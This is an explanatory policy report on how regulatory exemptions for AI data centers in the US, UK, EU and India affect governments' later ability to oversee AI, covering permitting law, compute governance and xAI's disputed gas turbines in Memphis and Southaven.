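# Regulatory exemptions for AI data centers and governments' later power over AI

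## What a carve-out is and what leverage over AI means

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. Policy writers call these chips and the data centers that house them "compute". Compute needs a lot of electricity. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide from the research service of the US Congress, reports that US data centers of all kinds used about 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national electricity consumption. It also cites a Department of Energy study that projects a share of 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030.

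Many governments want more AI data centers built soon. To get them, US federal agencies have loosened environmental rules, and several states have limited the power of towns and counties to refuse them. Each such measure is a carve-out, meaning an exemption from, or shortcut through, rules that would otherwise apply to a project. The same governments may later want AI companies to do things the companies would rather not do, such as submit a model to outside tests or stop a training run. Permission to build is different from power over AI, and the argument over carve-outs depends on how closely the two are connected.

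### How a data center gets approved

No single office can approve a 1-gigawatt data center on private farmland. Running at full power all year, it would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, close to a twentieth of what all US data centers used in 2024.

The developer usually starts with the city or county. If the zoning does not allow the project, local officials must vote on whether to change it, and they can refuse. If the zoning already allows the project, local staff only check the plans against existing standards, which leaves them little room to ask for more. Building and fire officials then review the generators, fuel tanks and batteries, and inspect the site before anyone moves in.

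State agencies handle air and water approvals, often while the local reviews are still under way. Backup generators and any gas turbines that supply the site's main power emit pollutants, and above certain thresholds the developer needs an air permit before construction. The requirements come from the federal Clean Air Act, but state and local agencies issue most of the permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Many existing data centers never needed one. Virginia had over 660 data centers in November 2025 and listed 184 such permits. A gigawatt site with its own turbines would need one. State agencies also rule on new water rights and, in most states, on what the site discharges into rivers.

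Electricity is often the hardest part, because new power lines and plants take several years longer to build than the data center itself. A site this large would normally connect straight to the high-voltage transmission system. The utility or grid operator first studies whether the grid could carry the new demand on the hottest and coldest days of the year. If it could not, the developer waits for new equipment. The utility is a monopoly, and a state commission approves its rates. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting very large customers. But according to the law firm White & Case, FERC "expressly declined to assert any new jurisdiction" over the connections themselves, which states have historically regulated.

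Some developers would rather build their own power plants than wait. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would be powered this way, though only 2.2 percent of the announced private generation was running by mid-2026.

Whether a data center needs a federal permit depends on its site and power supply. Filling a wetland takes a permit, in most states from the Army Corps of Engineers. A new interstate gas pipeline needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and a new reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Federal approvals like these normally trigger the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A developer that avoids wetlands and buys power from the local utility may need no federal permit and therefore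 no NEPA study, although some states have similar laws.

The "vast majority" of projects sit on private land, so developers need authorization from states and localities, according to Liu, Thornton and Stock's *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (2026). On federal land, the agency that manages the land must agree. Federal facilities are generally immune from state permitting unless Congress waives the immunity, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. In July 2025 the Department of Energy announced four of its own sites for AI data centers.

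The public has input at only some approval steps. The table shows the rules in one state, Utah, from the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026).

| Approval in Utah | Who decides | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City or county | Speak at a planning commission hearing |
| Plans that already fit the zoning | City or county staff | Generally nothing |
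| Building and fire codes | Local officials | Generally nothing |
| Air permit | State air division | Comment for at least 30 days |
| New or changed water right | State Engineer | Protest within 20 days |
| Large power contract with the utility | Public Service Commission | Follow a public docket, with no guaranteed comment period |

### Three kinds of carve-out

A permitting exemption removes or shortens one step in the approval process and leaves the other steps in place. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that exempts "islanded" power sources, such as gas plants that feed a data center directly, from rules on certain pollutants that cause acid rain. If the imagined data center had such a plant, the plant would be exempt from those rules, but the county would still have to zone the land. The 2026 permitting act, which President Trump signed on December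 3, falls largely into this category.

A special zone changes the rules, or who makes them, inside a boundary. Many countries have used special economic zones, areas with lighter or different rules, to attract investment. Utah has something close to one for land use. Its Military Installation Development Authority, a state body, applies its own plans and standards in its project areas instead of the ordinary city or county process, though other state and federal requirements still apply. A zone doesn't have to shift power, however. Utah's Inland Port Authority also draws project areas and helps finance infrastructure in them, but local governments keep their authority over land use.

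Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. A West Virginia statute forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). Preemption can also be much narrower. Congress could remove state and local constraints on data centers altogether, or bar only those that add to or differ from federal law, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 congressional research report. It could also copy the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal minimum and lets states go further.

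Preemption moves power from one level of government to another. When West Virginia preempted its counties, they lost a veto and the state gave up none of its own powers. Anyone who claims that carve-outs weaken "government" therefore has to specify which government, and whether the one that gained power wants to use it. A state that overrides its counties to get data centers built may have little interest in regulating them.

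### Leverage and the four parts of oversight capacity

Leverage here means a government's ability to use law, information or bargaining to make AI developers do what they would not otherwise do. To use this leverage, a government needs oversight capacity, which has four parts.

Legal authority is the power to require, forbid or punish. New York's governor used it in July 2026 to pause state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules for them.

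Information means knowing what companies have built and what they do with it. Governments have little of this information. There are no comprehensive statistics even on how much electricity US data centers use, which is one reason estimates vary. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a pause on data center development until officials had audited every project seeking a connection to the state's main grid. Texas was using its control over grid connections, which developers need, to find out what they were planning.

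Staff are the people who can understand the filings and act on them. A rural planning office may only ever review one gigawatt-scale project, while the company proposing it builds them regularly. The 2026 permitting act promises local authorities technical help in assessing projects, but Liu and colleagues found the details still unclear.

A government's bargaining position depends on what a developer still needs from it and how easily the developer could get that elsewhere. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer communities more, possibly including paved roads or a new school, to avoid an "effective social veto". A government with nothing to withhold can only ask for such concessions. More than 300 organizations have joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of their power,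 but the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

A carve-out can shrink one of these parts and enlarge another. Suppose a state places the imagined data center in a special zone, cancels the county's zoning vote, and in return requires the owner to report its chip count and power use every month. The county loses legal authority and bargaining position, while the state gains information that neither government had before. An exemption without conditions can shrink more than one part at once. Some private-generation deals in Utah, for example, involve little or no review by the Public Service Commission, so the state gives up both a decision and the public docket that would have come with it.

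All of these examples concern land, water and power. Officials don't have to ask what the chips will compute at any step of the approval process. A government that wants influence over AI models has to find a way to extend its control from the building to the models, and many researchers think it can do so through compute.

### Why compute looks governable

The standard statement of that view comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper gives compute four properties that make it easier to govern:

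- **Detectable.** Frontier training takes thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the relevant size, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds the chips can keep others off them, if need be by cutting the power or the network. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time.
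- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed in operations per second.
- **Made by few suppliers.** One company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on lithography machines that only one other company, ASML, makes.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and algorithms low on the first two and medium on the others. They argue that the four properties let governments see who is developing what, steer resources toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. They acknowledge that finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it, and that some dangerous specialised systems may need little compute. They also note that large data centers are hard to hide partly because building them involves complex permitting and power allocation. An exemption could reduce the records this process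 creates, though satellites could still spot a gigawatt campus.

Later writers have mostly accepted the four properties and debated how useful they are and for how long. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield concludes that governments could require companies to accept oversight as a condition of amassing large numbers of chips.

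Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more sceptical about the tools. Existing rules depend on companies' self-reported figures, and in January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the US order that required such reports. Cloud companies' billing records already show who uses how many chips, and software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested that software against an operator who is trying to fool it. Meters built into the chips would be harder to cheat, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

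The deeper dispute is over how long the most capable AI will keep coming from large data centers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If a model takes ten times that amount to train today, the compute needed to match it would fall below that threshold in a little over two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one. Companies can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training thresholds, and adds that a threshold for running models would also become less effective over time.

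These trends weaken the case for fixed thresholds more than the case for monitoring large sites. Barnett points out that if dangerous amounts of this extra computing still need big clusters, those clusters may already be monitored. Barnett would also rather see chips in a few large, trackable data centers than scattered among small buyers. Yet Barnett says that investments that assume continued AI progress, including data centers, will make restraint politically harder, so the same large sites that make AI easier to inspect also make it harder to stop.

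### Less leverage, more, or about the same

Do carve-outs for AI data centers leave governments with less power over AI development later, more, or about the same?

Some people think exempting AI data centers from regulation leaves governments with less power over AI later. They argue that developers need permits, which governments can refuse, so waiving a permit gives up leverage. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* recommends keeping permitting "firmly under state and local control".

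Those who think carve-outs give governments more leverage over AI argue that developers want land and power badly enough to accept conditions in exchange, much as Belfield would make access to chips conditional on oversight. They also argue that a government can most easily inspect compute on its own soil.

Those who think carve-outs leave governments with about the same leverage over AI argue that permits were never a tool for overseeing it. The air regulator described in the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Data Centers*, for example, regulates the engines and turbines on the site but has no direct say over the data center's operations.

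## What governments have exempted to speed data centers

Since July 2025 the US government has loosened the rules for data centers through an executive order, an agency's interpretation of a pollution law, and an act of Congress. A later president can revoke an executive order alone, but changing an act requires both chambers of Congress. How much power a later government regains therefore depends on the legal form of each exemption as well as the rule it removed.

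### Executive Order 14318

President Trump signed the order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on July 23, 2025. A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but not to change a statute. The order therefore consists mostly of instructions to agencies, and most of its effect depends on what they do next.

The help goes to "Qualifying Projects". A project can qualify in any of four ways:

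- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

Every data center project passes the load test, because the order defines such a project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The $500 million test therefore matters mainly for the suppliers that the order also covers, such as chip factories, gas turbines and transmission lines. A secretary can also designate a supplier that meets neither test.

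The order's definition requires the load to serve AI "inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation", so it depends on what the chips are for, which is not a factor in ordinary permits. Yet sponsors don't have to report anything about their chips or models in return. The order also revoked Executive Order 14141, in which President Biden had attached conditions to AI sites on federal land.

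Several of the instructions concern NEPA. An agency can skip a detailed study when an action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally has no significant environmental effect. Agencies had ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers, so that other agencies could adopt them. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, would then coordinate new ones. An agency may create a new exclusion on "any sufficient basis", and it decides what is sufficient.

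Federal money can also trigger a NEPA study, because funding a project may count as a federal action. Under the order, agencies presume that support worth less than half of a project's cost does not give them enough control over the project to count as a federal action. A $10 billion campus could receive almost $5 billion in federal loans, grants or tax incentives without a NEPA study of that support. The order also requires the Commerce Department to start an initiative to offer such support, which can include agreements to buy a project's output.

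The order also opens a fast track called FAST-41, after the part of a 2015 transport law that created it. Agencies agree on a timetable for a large project's federal permits and post it on a public dashboard. A data center can be listed first as a "transparency project" and later become a "covered project", which brings the full benefits. This fast track may increase public information, since anyone can see which federal permits a project needs and when agencies expect to decide.

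The order's provisions on federal land affect state power the most, because federal facilities are generally immune from state permitting. The Interior and Energy Departments must offer sites, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases through competitive bidding.

Agencies have acted on some of this. The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department named its four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Army Corps of Engineers had to review its nationwide permits, which approve whole classes of minor wetland work in advance. When it reissued them in January 2026, it listed data centers among the commercial developments that one permit covers. That permit allows the loss of at most half an acre of wetland or other waters, so a large campus on wet ground would still need an individual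 permit.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must revise air, water and toxic-waste rules that affect qualifying projects. In September 2025 it announced plans to let developers start building the parts of a site that produce no emissions before they get an air permit. The regulator could still refuse the permit, but by then the buildings could already be standing.

A later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, which had lasted about six months. Developers could not sue to keep it, because the order creates no enforceable rights. But revocation would not cancel a signed lease or a loan the government had already paid out. Any regulation an agency had changed would also stay in force until the agency changed it again, which usually takes a proposal, public comments and a final rule.

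### Gas plants that stay off the grid

The EPA's 2026 guidance on "islanded" power is narrower. It places power plants with no connection to the public grid outside the Clean Air Act's acid rain program, which Congress created in 1990 mainly with coal-burning utilities in mind. Plants in the program must hold an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emit, measure their emissions continuously, and report the results to the EPA.

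Natural gas contains very little sulfur, so a gas plant would need few allowances. The exemption from monitoring may matter more. Plants in the program report their hourly emissions and power output, and the EPA publishes the data. If a plant serves a single data center, those figures would show roughly how much power the data center was using. Unless another program requires the same reports, the exemption removes one of the few public measures of a data center's activity.

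A gigawatt plant would still need an ordinary air permit, which can limit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. The state or local agency that issues the permit keeps its power to set conditions.

The exemption covers only plants that stay off the grid, which are also the plants a state has the least control over. The Texas governor's audit, for example, covers only projects that seek a grid connection. Long waits for grid connections are probably a far bigger reason for developers to stay off the grid than acid rain rules are, but the guidance gives them another reason. Few of these plants are running yet.

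A later EPA could withdraw the guidance without the long process of issuing a regulation. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an agency may change its interpretation of a rule without first asking for public comment. A court might also reject the interpretation, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Either way, owners who had relied on the exemption to build plants would probably ask for time to comply.

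### The 2026 permitting act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is much harder to reverse. Republican Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic Senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate then moved the text into H.R. 2347, a House bill about taxes on damages from sexual-abuse lawsuits, and passed it 62–33 on November 19, according to LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), a running record of the bill. The House accepted the Senate's text 249–176 on December 1. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

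The fight over the permitting bill did not follow party lines. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other. The sponsors amended the bill in November to answer some of its critics, so analyses from October do not always match the law. The amendment is 77 pages long, according to Roberts' *The federal permitting bill has been updated. What changed?* (2026).

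The act makes environmental reviews fewer and shorter by narrowing the category of "major federal actions" that trigger NEPA and exempting more types of project from detailed study. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, gives examples from a congressional research analysis: certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and some infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. Johansson notes that these exclusions are narrower than they sound, and that excluding a project from NEPA does not approve it. The pipeline work still needs any other permits it needed before.

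Some exclusions would help data centers indirectly. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), which discusses the October version, supports exclusions for upgrading existing gas pipelines and for "reconductoring" (putting higher-capacity wires on existing power lines). Reconductoring could let a utility bring more power to a data center without seeking a new route.

The act would also change how agencies decide whether a study is necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the bill as introduced would let an agency combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, though not overlapping ones that have size or cost limits. An agency could also skip its own study if a state, a tribe or another federal process had already produced an equivalent one. Other agencies would have to accept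 the lead agency's decision about what level of review a project needed. In November, Democrats on the Senate's ENR and EPW committees published *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, which lists no changes to this section but does list a clarification that agencies can reuse an earlier analysis of a different but similar project.

Using a state's study makes sense when the study is good. But in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October version, Bookbinder (2026) objected that the bill set no standard for the adequacy of the substitute review. The effect will vary by state, because some states have strong environmental review laws and others have none.

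EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports deadlines of one or two years for the studies that remain. Congress set the same limits in 2023, one year for shorter environmental assessments and two for full impact statements, but agencies could extend them. Bookbinder described the new deadlines as "stringent (and enforceable)". How much time developers save will depend partly on the NEPA procedures that agencies must rewrite by June 1, 2027, and on whether agencies have enough staff to follow them.

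The act also gives NEPA a more modest stated purpose. According to the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a review produces "an informational document", and nothing in the law "mandates a particular outcome". Courts had already read NEPA this way, so an agency that found serious environmental harm could still approve a project if it had studied the harm properly.

NEPA never required an agency to reject a harmful project, so much of its force came from the courts, which could cancel an approval or stop construction until the agency fixed a bad study. BAAJA removes most of that threat, as Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) explains.

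Suppose a gigawatt data center campus needs an Army Corps permit to fill a wetland, and a neighbor thinks the Corps's study ignored the risk of flooding. Under the old rules, the neighbor had up to six years to sue and could ask the judge to halt construction. Now the neighbor must have raised the issue during the public comment period, must allege direct harm, and must sue within 150 days. If the court agrees that the study was flawed, it can only send the study back to the Corps. Construction can continue in the meantime, and the campus may be running before the Corps finishes.

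The court can no longer issue a preliminary injunction, an early order to stop work, solely because of a possible NEPA violation. The wording seems to allow an injunction on other grounds, such as a permit that violates the Clean Water Act itself. The 150-day limit applies to suits filed since December 3, even if they challenge older reviews. The rule about comments applies only to projects whose comment period came after that date.

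The act also now sends most of the cases straight to the federal court of appeals for the region where the project sits. Cases about projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act go to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., according to the ENR and EPW Democrats. So challenges to a campus's wetland permit and to the interstate pipeline that supplies the campus could end up in different courts.

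The weaker remedy is a more serious problem than the short deadline, which Bookbinder does not consider the main problem. Groups that took part in a review usually know quickly whether they want to sue, and they need only a one-page petition to open a case in an appeals court. Writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies, NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials who act in bad faith. An agency that wants to approve a data center quickly now risks little by doing a poor study.

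Supporters can point to how long the lawsuits took. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster building, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, according to Joule Post. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. In a July 2025 study of wind and solar projects that had completed full impact statements, Resources for the Future found that nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects faced court challenges. Challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest.

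These figures show that lawsuits against energy projects were common and slow, but they may overstate how much time the act will save. Opponents are more likely to sue over difficult projects, which would probably have taken longer anyway, so the lawsuits may not explain the whole 15-month gap. Cases that reach an appeals court also tend to take longer than most. None of these figures covers data centers, many of which never needed a NEPA study.

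Within the federal government, these changes mostly move power from the courts to the executive branch. The Corps can still refuse the wetland permit or attach conditions to it, but people outside government lose much of their ability to make the Corps take its own study seriously. These parts of the act would not greatly hinder an administration that wanted to be strict with data centers. When it approved a project on tough terms, it might welcome the protection from lawsuits by the developer's opponents.

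Data centers dominated the public argument over the bill. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports a poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Opponents planned from the first hours to tie the bill to data centers, while some supporters insisted that it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap News rejects both accounts, and the bill's contents support that judgment. Four of its policies apply to data centers.

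The general speed-up helps data centers mainly through the transmission lines, gas pipelines and reactors that supply them. The act also has "project certainty" provisions. One of them, section 1401, limits an agency's power to withdraw an approval from any project that has all its federal permits. Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* that critics fear the bill would accelerate the data center boom and lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land.

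Another policy makes data centers pay more. The act behind it requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set rules that protect other electricity customers from the costs of large "computational loads", and EconoTimes reports that eligible data centers will pay for transmission built for them. The act also provides for collecting data on these loads and creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program to help local authorities assess projects.

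The last three policies expand what governments can demand or know about electricity and local effects, though not about AI models. The act is therefore not purely deregulatory. Congress gave developers faster approvals and fewer lawsuits, but it also gave regulators a new source of information about the companies that use the most power.

### Zones and fast tracks abroad

Other governments want data centers too, and have given up different things to get them.

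Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and by early 2026 the government had also named zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. A site generally had to show it could get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. In return, it gets help with planning and priority for a grid connection. The government has also promised cheaper electricity for zones in parts of Scotland and northern England.

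Planning law still applies in British growth zones. The local council normally decides whether to allow a data center, but a minister can take over the decision. Since January 2026, developers of large data centers have also been able to ask for the national process for power stations and airports, in which a minister decides.

British courts can still cancel an approval. In 2025 a minister overruled a council in Buckinghamshire and approved a data center at Iver, outside the zones. Campaign groups sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that its handling of the environmental assessment had made the approval legally flawed. Under the new American rules, a court that found a NEPA study flawed would have to let the project proceed while the agency corrected the study.

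The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal, so it has not yet exempted anyone. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission said the act is meant to help at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permitting for projects that meet requirements on resource efficiency and innovation. Those requirements concern energy and water more than control over AI. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the terms, and national and local authorities would still issue most permits.

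India's main offer, made in its February 2026 budget, is a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies. It covers income from serving customers worldwide through data centers in India. To serve Indian customers, the foreign company must go through an Indian reseller, so India can still tax that business. If an Indian affiliate of the cloud company operates the data center, tax officials will accept a profit of 15 percent on the affiliate's costs, which avoids disputes over what the affiliate should have charged.

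The tax holiday leaves India's environmental, land and power rules in place, but it lasts two decades. India's parliament could repeal it sooner, and it has changed tax terms on foreign investors before. In 2012, after the telecom company Vodafone had won in the Supreme Court, parliament imposed a tax on past deals. Vodafone and the energy company Cairn later won international arbitration cases, and India repealed the tax in 2021. That experience may make the government hesitate to end the data center holiday early.

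The table compares these measures, with the EU's as the Commission has described it.

| Instrument | Check it removes | Check it leaves | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14318 | Some NEPA studies, through new exclusions and a presumption about federal funding; state and local vetoes where projects move to federal land | Federal permits that statutes require; state and local approval on private land | A president can revoke it; signed leases, loans and changed regulations need separate action |
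| EPA guidance on islanded power | Acid rain allowances and continuous emissions reports for off-grid plants | Construction permits for large sources of air pollution; local zoning | The EPA can withdraw it, or a court can reject its reading of the law |
| 2026 permitting act | NEPA studies for more federal actions; most court orders that halt projects over a flawed study | Agencies' power to refuse or condition permits; state and local zoning | Congress must pass a new law |
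| UK AI Growth Zones | Part of the wait for power; the council's decision, if a minister takes the case | Planning law and court review | Ministers can change the policy; revoking a planning permission usually means paying compensation |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act (proposal) | Some permitting steps for efficient projects | National and local permits | Lawmakers can amend or reject it; after adoption, a new EU law |
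| India's tax holiday to 2047 | Income tax on foreign cloud companies' global sales from Indian data centers | Land, power and environmental rules; tax on sales to Indian customers | Parliament can repeal it, at a risk of disputes with investors |

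## The case that fast-tracking gives leverage away

Critics of fast-tracking argue that governments can demand the most from a developer before they approve its project. Once the data center is running, they say, its owner no longer needs that approval, and officials have to bargain for anything more. If the critics are right, a government that fast-tracks data centers now will find it harder to make AI companies accept new rules later.

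The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) sets out the most detailed alternative. It comes from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, which mainly wants to protect communities from pollution, higher bills and lost tax revenue. Earthjustice makes a related argument against the 2026 permitting act because it wants to preserve environmental law. Unlike either group, some members of Congress would make new AI laws a condition of building, by halting all construction until the country has AI safeguards.

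### Why approval is the time to ask

A developer can't build without approval, even if it has land and financing lined up. Officials can ask for a lot before they grant that approval, because they lose little by refusing. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* reports that commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion data center without knowing which company was behind it. The institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* reports that grassroots opposition had stopped at least 13 data centers in Indiana by December 2025, and it describes a "critical moment of opportunity" in such fights to get new protections into law.

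Many localities give up this chance through "by-right" approval, which automatically approves projects that already fit the zoning. A tight deadline can have a similar effect even where officials keep their discretion, because it gives them less time to work out what to ask for.

A condition that officials leave out at approval is harder to add later, because by then the developer has borrowed and built on the terms it was given, and the law may protect those terms. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), published before the bill became law, warned that the bill "minimizes upfront engagement, planning, and review" and would "cast permits in stone". If so, federal agencies would learn less about a project before approving it and could do less about what they learned afterwards. Earthjustice accepts that faster decisions could help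 the country build infrastructure it needs.

Each finished site also gives some people a reason to defend it. Workers want to keep their jobs, and a town that has budgeted for the tax revenue doesn't want to lose it. AI Now partly undercuts this point in its own research, where it argues that data centers bring fewer economic benefits than developers promise. If so, the defenders will mostly be the owner, its customers, and the officials who approved the project, though they may still be powerful.

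Fast-tracking can also remove the public hearing, where officials learn what residents object to. Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, accuses technology companies of manipulating democratic processes "to prioritize speed over accountability". Secrecy makes this worse. Of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, 25 had a nondisclosure agreement, according to AI Now. Tucson, Arizona, now requires all documents about a data center to be public 90 days before any public meeting, which a city couldn't do if it had to decide within 60 days.

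Tucson also shows that refusing a project gives a government little leverage if the developer can get land, water and power from another. Its city council rejected Project Blue, a data center proposal linked to Amazon, but the developer carried on with the project anyway.

### Permits that a county can revoke

For localities that can't or won't ban data centers, AI Now's main recommendation is the conditional use permit, which lets an owner use land in a way the zoning doesn't automatically allow, on terms that local officials set. The locality defines data centers as a separate land use so that no project, including an expansion, can qualify by right.

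Suppose a developer wants to build a gigawatt campus in a county with this system. The application must state the expected water and power use, noise and emissions, the value of any tax breaks, and the name of every company involved, including shell companies and financiers. The county holds hearings, then either rejects the application or approves it with binding conditions, such as a noise limit or a wage standard. Once the campus is running, the operator reports its water and electricity use every month. If the operator breaks a condition, the county can fine it, revoke the permit, or withdraw the certificate of occupancy that allows people to use the building.

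AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* stresses that the county keeps the power to revoke the permit for the life of the property. Fines alone may not deter violations much. In Benton County, Arkansas, the fine for breaking the data center ordinance is $1,000, which a company with a billion-dollar site would hardly notice. AI Now adds that some cities would have to amend their codes to impose larger fines, and should check whether they can lawfully withdraw occupancy.

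The AI Now Institute wants states to keep data centers out of special economic zones that offer favorable tax terms. Where a zone already exists, the institute's *Investigate and Improve Locally Specific Terms* suggests giving the locality full power to approve or reject data centers inside it, so that the locality can negotiate conditions.

A conditional use permit helps a county enforce the promises an operator made at approval, but it is less useful for securing new ones. A county can revoke the permit because the operator broke the noise limit, but generally not because officials later want something else. The permit therefore preserves leverage over issues that someone anticipated at approval, and few officials approving a data center in 2026 can anticipate what its owner's models will be able to do in 2030. A county that has come to rely on the site's taxes may also be reluctant to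 revoke the permit at all.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The critics' main example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and brought in gas turbines to power it. Local regulators treated them as temporary and at first required no permit. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines by spring 2025. In July 2025 the county health department issued an air permit for 15 turbines.

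xAI then did something similar across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). State officials told xAI in a letter that 27 generators qualified as "temporary" and "mobile", as Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*. The opponents found this absurd. They say each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

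xAI kept adding turbines while people argued about them. It had 18 in the summer of 2025. It added 19 between March and May 2026, bringing the total to 46, and the state treated the new ones as temporary too. Gizmodo reported that nobody was monitoring the pollution from any of them. According to court filings, there were 57 by June. Some homes are within a mile of the site, and six schools are within two miles.

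Mississippi eventually gave xAI an air permit to run 41 turbines at the site. Environmental and civil rights groups appealed the permit on April 9, 2026, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). Five days later, the NAACP sued xAI in federal court under the Clean Air Act for running turbines without permits. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP alongside the law center, says the EPA had already ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. In May, the NAACP asked the judge to stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued.

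In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, partly on national security grounds. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court in support, citing about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In October xAI told an appeals court that the US military "relies on Grok [xAI's main AI model] for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

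These arguments have not ended the lawsuit. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the federal government could join the case but could not end it on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the Justice Department asked Brown to declare that the suit could not go ahead over its objection. On October 30, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the suit, finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. The case continues, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), and the ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law.

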